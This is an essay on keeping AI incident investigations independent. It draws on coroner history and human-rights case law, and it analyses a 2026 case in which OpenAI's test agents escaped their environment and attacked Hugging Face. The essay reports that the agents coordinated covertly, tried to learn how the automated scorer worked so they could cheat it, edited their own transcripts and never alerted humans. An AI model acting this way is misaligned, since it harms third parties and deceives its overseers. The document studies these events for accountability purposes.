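# Keeping AI incident investigation independent: lessons from coroners and medical examiners

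## What makes the investigation of an AI incident independent?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm, or acted outside its limits in a way that could have. For example, a self-driving car might kill a pedestrian, or an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by operating software tools, might break into a computer without permission. The company that built the system is usually best placed to investigate, because it stores the records and employs the people who can read them. But it is also an interested party, one that stands to gain or lose from the findings. An investigation is independent to the extent that no interested party can steer its course or result.

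Coroners and medical examiners, who investigate sudden and violent deaths, have long faced this difficulty. They have had to rule on deaths in which police officers or jailers played a part, and have often relied on those same people for evidence, staff or money. Their experience is evidence about death investigation, so anything it suggests about AI is an inference by analogy.

### Reporting, investigating, punishing

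Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether they include near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts "near harm" events. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that lead to harm, and the "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act also rests mainly on harm that has already happened. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls can create a reportable "critical safety incident" before anyone is hurt, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Near misses matter especially for independence because they leave no victim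 to complain and the company may be the only witness.

Reporting an incident means telling an authority that it happened, investigating it means establishing the causes, and punishing means deciding, usually in a court or a regulator's office, whether somebody broke the law and what they owe. Under the AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. A company can meet these deadlines and still run the whole investigation itself. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), EU rules oblige providers to investigate their own incidents, but no specific rule obliges the providers of AI systems to report the result. A regulator may therefore hear of an incident within days without automatically receiving the company's findings about the causes.

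That account depends on records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds that an investigator is likely to need: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. The most important log for what follows is the transcript, the stored record of an AI agent's reasoning and actions during one run. The developer does not always have all of these records. Sidhu and colleagues point out that cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers may each see a part of an incident that the others cannot.

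### A death in a police cell

Suppose officers arrest a man outside a bar at midnight, hold him face down while they handcuff him, and lock him in a cell at the county jail. At five in the morning a guard finds him dead. This is a death in custody, which means a death during arrest, detention or imprisonment.

Who investigates a death depends on the place. A coroner is a public official who inquires into sudden, violent or unexplained deaths. Most American coroners are elected, and *Coroner and Medical Examiner Laws* (2015), a survey of state law by the CDC, the US public health agency, found that in most states they need not be physicians. In England and other Commonwealth countries, the coroner is typically a lawyer with a role close to a judge's (Weedn, 2026, *Comparative Models of Medicolegal Death Investigation*). A medical examiner is an appointed official, usually a doctor, who does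 the same work, and medical examiners' offices now cover more than half of the American population. In some American counties, the sheriff, who is the elected head of the county police force, is also the coroner and is known as the sheriff-coroner. In the invented case, the sheriff-coroner would both command the guards and rule on the death.

*Overview of the Medicolegal Death Investigation System in the United States* (Hanzlick, 2003) found that coroners and medical examiners most often worked in a separate office of their own, and next most often in a public safety or law enforcement department.

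The body goes to a forensic pathologist, a doctor trained to establish by autopsy how a person died. She finds bruises across the back, an enlarged heart and cocaine in the blood. She must officially determine both the cause and the manner of death. The cause is the injury or disease that killed him, which here could be heart disease, cocaine poisoning or lack of oxygen under the officers' weight. The manner is the death's official classification as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Three of the five are plausible for this man. Her answers depend largely on what happened in the few minutes on the pavement, which she knows about mainly from the officers and whatever video the police pass on.

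"Homicide" on a death certificate means that another person's act led to the death, not that the act was a crime. A Commonwealth coroner similarly establishes who died, when, where and how, without deciding civil or criminal liability. The coroner may do this at an inquest, a public hearing that sometimes has a jury and that the law may require for a death in custody. American coroners rarely hold inquests. Later court cases may still rely on a coroner's findings, Weedn notes, so the people involved care a great deal about the wording.

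The officers in the invented case would prefer a ruling of "natural" or "accident". So would the county, which might have to pay damages, and perhaps the local prosecutor, who needs the officers as witnesses in other trials. The dead man's family may hope for "homicide". A party can have an interest in the ruling without having done anything wrong. If the officers are blameless, a ruling of "natural" from someone with no ties to them would clear them far more convincingly than one from their own sheriff.

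### Five points of control

A party can influence an investigation through five decisions, called points of control here. The table shows how each applies to the invented death and to an AI company that examines its own model.

| Point of control | The death in the cell | The AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The sheriff assigns detectives who work alongside the arresting officers. | The company assigns engineers who helped to build or release the model. |
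| Who holds the evidence | The jail keeps the cell video, the guards' log and the names of the other prisoners. | The company keeps the transcripts, the tool logs and the model itself. |
| What is in scope | The coroner looks at the hours in the cell and leaves out the arrest. | The inquiry covers one faulty run and leaves out the decision to release the model. |
| Who pays or can dismiss the investigator | The county sets the pathologist's budget, and the sheriff can send the next body to somebody else. | The managers who approved the release pay the investigators and can end their contract. |
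| Who controls the published finding | A sheriff-coroner enters "accident" where the pathologist wrote "homicide". | The company's lawyers shorten the report, delay it or keep it private. |

An investigation can lose its independence when someone other than the investigator controls even one step of it. In countries where police or prosecutors run death investigations, which include most of continental Europe, university professors often perform the autopsies and are praised for their independence. Yet Weedn observes that the police may choose which professor gets the case and can control what the professor learns about it. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company, could be in much the same position if the company selects the transcripts or can cut paragraphs from the report.

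### The legal tests

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects life, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as requiring states to investigate when someone is killed by force. The Court set out what makes such an investigation independent in *Jordan v United Kingdom* (2001). An officer of the Royal Ulster Constabulary, then the police force of Northern Ireland, had shot and killed Pearse Jordan, who was unarmed, and officers of the same force investigated. The Court held that investigators need "a lack of hierarchical or institutional connection but also a practical independence" from those implicated. As an example of investigators without practical independence, it cited a Turkish case in which the prosecutor had relied too heavily on information from the gendarmes whose conduct was in question.

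The British government replied that an independent monitoring body had supervised the Jordan investigation. One of its members sat in on interviews with the officer who fired, and the body had to approve the force's choice of lead investigator. The Court did not accept this as a sufficient safeguard, because officers connected with those under investigation had still done practically all of the work, and all of them answered to the same chief constable. The Court also found fault with the inquest, because nobody could compel the officer who fired to testify and the jury could state only who had died and the date, place and cause. It did accept that a coroner may limit the scope of an inquest to matters that directly caused the death. If the reasoning carries over to AI, a company's internal inquiry does not become independent just because an outsider supervises it.

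*Mustafa Tunç v Turkey* (2015) shows that an investigation can pass the test without being fully independent. Cihan Tunç, a young serviceman, died of a gunshot wound at a guard post in 2004. A military prosecutor concluded that it was an accident, and a military court reviewed his decision. The army had some influence over the careers of both the prosecutor and the judges, because the commander of a military unit appraised them and the appraisals counted towards promotion. The Court nevertheless found no breach of Article 2, by twelve votes to five. It held that investigators must be "sufficiently independent" of the people and structures whose responsibility is in question, but need not be absolutely independent. Where formal independence is doubtful, the Court looks more closely at how the investigation was conducted, including whether investigators followed the obvious leads or gave too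 much weight to a suspect's account. The prosecutor in this case had no ties to the main suspect, went straight to the hospital, ordered swabs from the suspect's hands and took the possibility of an unlawful killing seriously. The Court also stressed that suspicion fell on one conscript and not on the security forces as an institution.

The five dissenting judges read the same file very differently. Nobody had taken fingerprints from the rifle, the file contained no record of a search for the bullet, and the authorities had laid cement over the earth floor before the reconstruction of the shooting. The dissenters objected mainly to the thoroughness of the investigation, but their disagreement with the majority also shows why it is hard to judge independence by conduct. Twelve judges considered the gaps minor and five considered them serious, and a court that reviews a case years later has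 only the evidence that somebody chose to collect. A lack of independence would be harder to excuse in an AI incident that called the company's own decisions into question than it was in the Tunç case, because the company itself would be under suspicion.

The Minnesota Protocol (2016), the United Nations standard for investigating potentially unlawful deaths, is stricter. It requires investigators to be independent "institutionally and formally, as well as in practice and perception" at every stage. The "presumed or known wishes of any party" must not unduly alter their decisions, so the rule also covers an investigator who receives no instruction but acts on a guess about what the boss wants. The protocol requires deaths in custody to be reported without delay to an authority independent of the one that held the prisoner. It also generally presumes that the state is responsible for these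 deaths, because the state had control. Investigators must be able to compel witnesses and demand evidence, and must have enough money and qualified staff.

The European test binds states, not companies. The protocol also addresses states, though its text describes it as relevant to businesses that have a responsibility to respect the right to life. Both can be used to judge whether an investigation of an AI company is independent, but a victim could not enforce either against the company.

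### Competence and accountability are separate matters

An independent investigator can still be bad at the job. Hanzlick reported that a coroner in Georgia typically had to be a registered voter of at least 25 with a high-school diploma and no felony conviction, and to take one week of training a year. A coroner with only those qualifications may be independent of the police and still misread a bruise. The engineers who built an AI model may understand its behaviour better than anyone outside the company, but they aren't independent, because they work for an interested party.

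An investigator can be independent without being accountable, that is, without having to answer for their own work. In the Jordan case the Court did not doubt the independence of Northern Ireland's Director of Public Prosecutions, who decided against charging the officer. But he gave the family no reasons, and no court there could make him give any. One remedy for unexplained decisions is a fresh review of the case by investigators who had no part in the first finding. This works only if the evidence survives, which is one reason *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends what developers should keep and make available to investigators as well as what they should report. Accountability can also damage independence. Whoever can remove an investigator for careless work can also remove one for unwelcome findings, so it matters a good deal who holds that power.

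### Why look at deaths and not air crashes?

Most published proposals for investigating AI incidents borrow from aviation. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) makes the clearest case for doing so. Macrae uses the film's Blade Runners, who secretly hunt down and destroy rogue androids, to represent governance that looks for a single culprit, punishes it and works out of public view. "Tin kickers" is a nickname for air crash investigators, who examine the whole system, including the regulator, and do not assign blame or liability. They involve everyone concerned in working out what went wrong but keep authority over their findings and recommendations.

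*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigation authorities. It adds that aviation keeps operators, regulators and investigators separate, and that without this separation operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Nuclear power is another common model, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that draws on both industries.

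The argument for leaving blame out of an investigation is that people speak more freely when their words cannot be used to convict them. But the Jordan judgment holds that, under Article 2, an effective investigation into a killing by state agents must be capable of leading to the identification and punishment of those responsible. Coroners fall between these two approaches because they do not decide liability, but others may use their findings to establish it. Independence does not guarantee results under the aviation model either. Macrae recounts that after a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla did not even acknowledge the recommendations of federal investigators.

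Death investigation is a useful model for AI incidents because investigators have often faced a scene controlled by someone with a stake in the outcome. A death in a cell happens on the premises of the people under suspicion, as an AI agent's run usually does, whereas outsiders can see plane wreckage in a field. The English office of coroner, formally established in 1194, served partly as a check on sheriffs whom the Crown suspected of diverting its revenues. The United States has since used both elected and appointed investigators at the same time, some inside law enforcement and some outside it, which allows comparisons that aviation does not.

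The comparison with death investigation has limits. A company can copy a transcript and rerun a model, while a pathologist has only one body, which decays. Many AI incidents also cause no deaths, so a coroner would have no reason to investigate them.

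## How far have companies controlled investigations of their own AI failures?

The fullest public record of a company investigating its own AI concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, agents the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets. OpenAI held the transcripts, ran the systems the agents had escaped from and employed the people who had set the test. It investigated the incident itself and invited three outsiders to conduct a narrower inquiry. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the conditions OpenAI attached as well as the findings, so readers can see who held each of the five points of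 control.

### The attack and the missed warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a short string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Many agents given one of these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some were allowed enough computation to keep looking for days.

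OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and from July 8 they used it as a message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the test answers, although Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that media accounts had commonly treated the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding them. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. Most of those that METR studied hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so an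 agent could have passed by handing in the answer.

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's. According to the report, an internal team noticed around May 26 that an agent was using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The company says the significance of the agents' messages to one another was not apparent at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting incidents. The new message board appeared a day after the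 tests resumed.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after an alert about its systems on July 19 prompted a search. When the two companies compared notes on July 20, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI went public the next day. On this account, OpenAI was slow to notice the problem but disclosed it quickly once it knew. Because Hugging Face had its own logs, OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet for long.

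No outsider held comparable records of what happened on July 19. That day, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Some of these agents came from a different unreleased model and had picked up keys the earlier agents left behind. Almost everything the public knows about these events comes from OpenAI, which described them in its report.

OpenAI first investigated using its own staff, outside lawyers, and experts hired to assist those lawyers, including the security company CrowdStrike. American companies often hire experts through their lawyers, partly because this can let them argue later that the experts' work is privileged and need not be given to a court or an opponent. It is not known whether OpenAI intends to argue this. The company said little during the review. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that other AI executives were pressing it for details, and that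 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on.

### What OpenAI let the outsiders ask

On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour. The first six closely resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

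The question was fair, and METR found that impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating. But the question focused on the test, and none on the list concerned the people who let the test continue after June 27 or restarted it on July 7. The agreement also left out three topics from METR's earlier proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope.

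OpenAI set the review window, June 26 to July 13. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR's analysis supported the end date, finding that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on July 13. But the window excluded the first message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Even within the window, METR saw only one transcript from before July 6 and had to accept OpenAI's word that nothing critical to the attack had happened in the days between.

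The end date also weakened the evidence from inside the window. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it and could perhaps have edited or deleted messages. METR thought such tampering unlikely, because agents in the transcripts it had seen sometimes tried to delete messages and failed. But it could not check, because it had no transcripts from the days in question. A coroner would be in a similar position if she could examine a dead man's hours in the cell but could not ask who had handled his body before it reached the mortuary.

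### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the first sets of records were incomplete and OpenAI twice invited them back.

| Visit | Records from OpenAI | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; part of the message board, then a full copy late on the last day | No confident conclusions, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how complete the records were |
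| August 5–6 | The same set of about 285 transcripts, with more explanation of how OpenAI had chosen them | A better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but great uncertainty about how well they had coordinated |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that some agents had falsified parts of it |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but it does not show how much was missed. METR tested the set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and checking whether the agents that wrote them were in it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and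 concluded that the selected transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the attack activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and handed over every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the main message board. This time METR could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. It estimated that the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

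When the investigators had only the smaller set, they took "PHASEONE", which appears all over the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the larger set, on their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually a main organiser that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

There is no evidence that OpenAI picked the first transcripts to mislead. On August 3 METR had offered it a choice between supplying a much broader set of records and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly described. OpenAI chose to publish sooner, saying the broader set would take substantial extra time to assemble, but reversed that decision after its own check confirmed how much was missing. The company therefore deserves some credit for the final result. Had it not reversed the decision, the outside investigators would have published a report that disclosed its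 limits but missed the falsified records altogether. They could ask for data but had no direct access to the systems that held it.

### Money, the missing model and the right to redact

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, which it needed to read the transcripts. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. The credits are a much weaker tie than a fee, since METR spent them on this investigation, but they made its work depend on OpenAI's cooperation from hour to hour. OpenAI also limited how fast the investigators could run the models, and had raised that limit tenfold by the third visit.

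About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the investigators could not question or rerun it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is easy to defend, but it also prevented the investigators from seeing how the model behaved under different conditions.

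OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it kept the right to remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report to the company. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR had some protection. It stated on the first page of its public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let METR describe the cut, METR could have left out that statement, and readers would have known that something was wrong.

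Besides influencing the redactions, OpenAI commented on successive drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. OpenAI sent its last edits on August 24, two days before publication. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance, although METR's findings had informed it, so only OpenAI could prepare for what the other party was about to publish.

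In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged a pressure that did not come from any contract term. They had been "consciously aware that we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers" into serious incidents in future, and this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They added that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. By the standard of the Minnesota Protocol, such pressure would be a problem even if OpenAI had asked for nothing. METR's candor makes the rest of the report more believable, but readers still cannot tell which passages the pressure affected.

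### A suspect as the research assistant

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has released to the public. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

These analysis agents made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR was more concerned that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was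 malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent look again, and it suggested that the first analysis agent might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR did not catch the model lying, but said it could not rule out lies that it had failed to notice. It spot-checked what it could of the analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages. METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol raises the same worry as the Turkish prosecutor's reliance on the gendarmes in the case cited in *Jordan*, but METR's investigators, unlike the prosecutor, knew about the problem and warned their readers. Using another company's model would have avoided this particular conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its confidential records.

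METR found clear evidence that agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. All the alterations it found were small and easy to spot, and they looked like experiments. The agents' reasoning suggests the alterations were meant to fool the automated scorer, not a human investigator. METR looked for subtler changes and found none, but a well-made falsification would be hard to detect.

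A company can therefore hand over every transcript it has, unaltered, and still pass on a false record. OpenAI told METR that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had, but that assurance doesn't cover anything the agents may have changed before OpenAI made its copy. In the jail example, the county might accurately copy a log that a guard had already rewritten. An investigator would want a second record that the guard could not reach. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face's own logs partly served that purpose.

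### Model behaviour and management decisions

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the most pointed criticism of these investigations in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that talk of rogue agents makes a management failure look like a natural event. People at OpenAI chose the goals, loosened the controls for some tests and decided to continue after the alerts. They write that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

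Their evidence is a timeline drawn mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures. It covers the 64 days from May 26, when the internal team noticed something odd, to July 29, when OpenAI found and shut down a last active version of the research model. It includes the June 27 advice to let the test continue, the July 5 discovery that agents had administrator access, and the restart two days later. They wrongly attach METR's count of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the board that responders saw on June 27. METR counted activity between July 8 and July 13 on a new board, after OpenAI had wiped the old one. The mistake makes the June decision look worse than it was, but it does not affect the sequence of warnings, which OpenAI itself partly conceded when it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

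This is largely right as a criticism of METR's scope. All seven questions concerned the models, their instructions or the test, and the effectiveness of the safeguards was expressly excluded. It is less fair as a criticism of the whole record, since OpenAI published the facts behind the timeline, though it left out the reasoning. For June 27, OpenAI gives the on-call staff's advice without explaining it, and for July 7 it reports only that the tests resumed. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had shown little self-reflection about its decision making and safety culture. OpenAI has said that it is separately reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind, so it may yet publish a fuller account itself.

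OpenAI made smaller omissions too. Forlini pointed out that it did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents and did not respond when she asked about them. METR's report describes them in outline. Each agent was to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used any other. OpenAI also left out the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier, and it included none of the code that Hugging Face had printed in its own, shorter report.

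Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They call this telling, but the order of events does not establish why the company dismissed the researchers. The dismissals still matter when weighing METR's interviews. METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI and found them forthcoming, but all nine were describing a failure of their employer.

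METR has replied to criticism of this kind by saying that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and supplied more data after complaints that some was missing. The findings were unflattering. Hundreds of agents joined an attack, often recognising in their own reasoning that it was out of bounds, and no agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human. A company intent on a whitewash would not have allowed those findings to appear. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* described OpenAI's response, including the changes it had promised, as the least the company could do.

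Both views can be right, because they concern different questions. The outside investigation produced reliable knowledge about what the agents did, and would have produced much less if OpenAI had stuck to its first offer. It established almost nothing about whether OpenAI's managers had acted responsibly, because the company did not let anyone ask. The precedent also does not bind other companies, or OpenAI in future incidents. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (which polices unfair business practices) and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries. Unlike METR, they can question the managers without an invitation.

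### Cruise: a report that left out the worst part

The older cases involve cars, and in one the company has admitted to a crime. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet.

Cruise held the video of the crash. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had shown officials footage only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned from another agency that the car then dragged a pedestrian. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. It then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024.

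The lawyers criticized Cruise's management for poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They said employees had tried to play the full video in several meetings, sometimes over a failing internet connection, and had relied on officials to notice the dragging without being told. On the main legal question, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had set out to mislead regulators.

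In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, for failing to report the crash fully. In November the Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with the settlement.

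The law firm Cruise hired published a good deal that embarrassed the company, so it would be too simple to say that Cruise bought a favourable report. The firm's finding about intent need not contradict Cruise's admission, since a firm can find no plan to deceive among the people it interviews while the company accepts responsibility for a false document. But the firm stopped short of the conclusion with the gravest consequences for Cruise, which was reached by an inquiry with the power to prosecute. Another agency's knowledge of the dragging also mattered, much as Hugging Face's logs did, because Cruise could control its own video but not what one regulator told another.

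### Tesla: who had the crash data?

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether the company had the evidence. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs wanted the data that the car had recorded around the moment of impact, and Tesla said for years that it could not find it.

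An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered information from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla later found its copy. The plaintiffs argued that the company had hidden the data, and Tesla denied doing so deliberately. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

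The verdict settled who was to blame for the crash but not why the data had gone missing, so it does not prove concealment. Tesla's statement that it could not find the data would have been very hard to challenge if the car's computer, which was outside the company's control, had been scrapped. A victim of an AI agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers would have no such computer to examine.

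### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

Much less is public about other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. NBC News reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website, an incident the company had not previously disclosed. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the public record remains incomplete. They also count at least a dozen other security incidents involving OpenAI that outside researchers or the companies concerned have made public since July.

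A company that has not disclosed an incident may be concealing it, but it may also have failed to notice it, still be investigating, or have thought it too minor to publish. Suppose a company's AI agent broke into a government database in June and the government heard of it only in September. The company may have known since June and withheld the information, or its monitoring may have failed and it discovered the break-in only in September while searching old transcripts. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without internal records that show when the company's staff first knew.

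## Why did many American cities replace elected coroners with appointed doctors?

From 1877 onwards, Massachusetts, New York City and many other places abolished the office of coroner and gave its medical work to appointed doctors, mainly because so many coroners had proved incompetent or corrupt. They did so even though an elected coroner is, on paper, far more independent than METR was when it investigated OpenAI by invitation and could not compel anyone to answer its questions. An elected coroner can investigate without being invited, can often summon witnesses and hold a public inquest, and usually stays in office until the next election even if a mayor or county board dislikes a ruling.

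### From the king's revenue to the county ballot

Medieval English coroners investigated deaths and looked after the king's revenue, such as the goods that convicted felons forfeited to the Crown. The reference publisher EBSCO describes the early coroners as mainly collectors of revenue connected with capital crimes. Inquests later became their main duty.

English colonists brought the inquest to America. Jeffrey Jentzen, a forensic pathologist and historian, explains in the National Association of Medical Examiners' *NAME Newsletter* (2021) that a coroner's jury had to declare whether a death was a felony or a mischance. Its verdict could send a case to trial or end it, so local jurors could restrain an overzealous prosecutor.

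Governors appointed most early American coroners. Plymouth Colony held the first election for coroner in 1636, but according to CSI: Dixie's *Origins of the Coroner's Office*, most states still appointed coroners well into the decades before the Civil War. From 1682, voters in each Delaware county chose two candidates and the governor commissioned one of them. Delaware Public Archives' *Coroner* dates direct election there to the constitution of 1831. Supporters of electing coroners made much the same argument as for electing sheriffs and judges. They argued that elected officials would answer to their neighbours, and that a distant governor could not hand out the posts to friends. The great majority of states eventually elected all three.

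### Three dollars a body

In practice, voters took little interest in the office. In Cleveland the coroner's name usually came last on the ballot. The county paid him three dollars for each body he viewed, however long it took, plus ten cents a mile for travel and ten cents for every hundred words of paperwork, but nothing extra for hearing witnesses. This rewarded him for viewing many bodies quickly, and the official causes of death for 1919 seem to reflect this. They include "Could be suicide or murder", "Could be diabetes or poison" and "Found crushed", all recorded without an autopsy. These problems persisted even though Cleveland's parties usually nominated physicians for the post.

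The political parties treated the coroner's office as a source of jobs. In the memoir *It's Time To Tell*, a man recalls managing the campaign of a New York coroner named Zucca, who then made him the office's official secretary. Undertakers had a more direct interest, since a coroner who also ran a funeral business could reach grieving families before his competitors. According to *Coroner of New York City*, prosecutors in 1897 charged one undertaker turned coroner and a colleague with billing for inquests that never took place.

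*Charles Norris and the evolution of forensic medicine* (Overton-Hennessy and Brownlee, 2026) reports that New York's coroners took bribes, some of them from families, to record a favourable cause or manner of death. A finding of suicide, for instance, might deprive a family of insurance money and damage its reputation. The paper also describes Patrick Riordan, a coroner and physician who kept his job despite being too drunk to find the bodies after a fatal train crash.

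### Massachusetts changes the profession

Massachusetts was the first state to replace coroners with medical examiners, in 1877, although the governor already appointed its coroners. A man who wanted the post would typically submit a petition with a few respectable names on it, so appointment had produced its own kind of patronage. The new law abolished the office of coroner and had the governor appoint medical examiners, "able and discreet men, learned in the science of medicine", to examine bodies. Judges took over the inquests.

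The division of labour was sensible, but the doctors' powers were narrow. Jentzen notes that the statute covered only deaths that appeared to be violent. This was a problem because the purpose of an examination was to find out whether a death was violent. George Magrath, a medical examiner in Boston, later said that he and his colleagues interpreted the wording broadly enough to include people found dead and people who died suddenly without a known illness. Medical examiners also needed written permission from the district attorney, the mayor or the town's selectmen before performing an autopsy, even if the death embarrassed one of those officials.

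### Wallstein's investigation

Reformers in New York spent more than twenty years trying to follow Massachusetts. An 1893 pamphlet, *The Coroner's System of New York City*, included a bill that would have moved the coroners' medical duties to the Board of Health. In February 1914, both houses of the state legislature considered bills to abolish the coroners. The city then had eleven coroners, elected by borough.

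The decisive investigation began when Mayor John Purroy Mitchel ordered his commissioner of accounts, Leonard Wallstein, to examine the coroners' finances and working methods. In June 1914 Wallstein's office asked the New York Academy of Medicine, a society of physicians, to help with the investigation and assess proposals for a replacement. In *Report on special examination of the accounts and methods* (1915), Wallstein reviewed the 65 men who had held the office since the five boroughs merged into one city in 1898. He concluded that "not one was thoroughly qualified by training or experience" for the work (reprinted by the bookseller Ptak, 2019). This was a strict standard, since some of the 65 were doctors, but most were laymen, including undertakers, saloon keepers, plumbers and estate agents.

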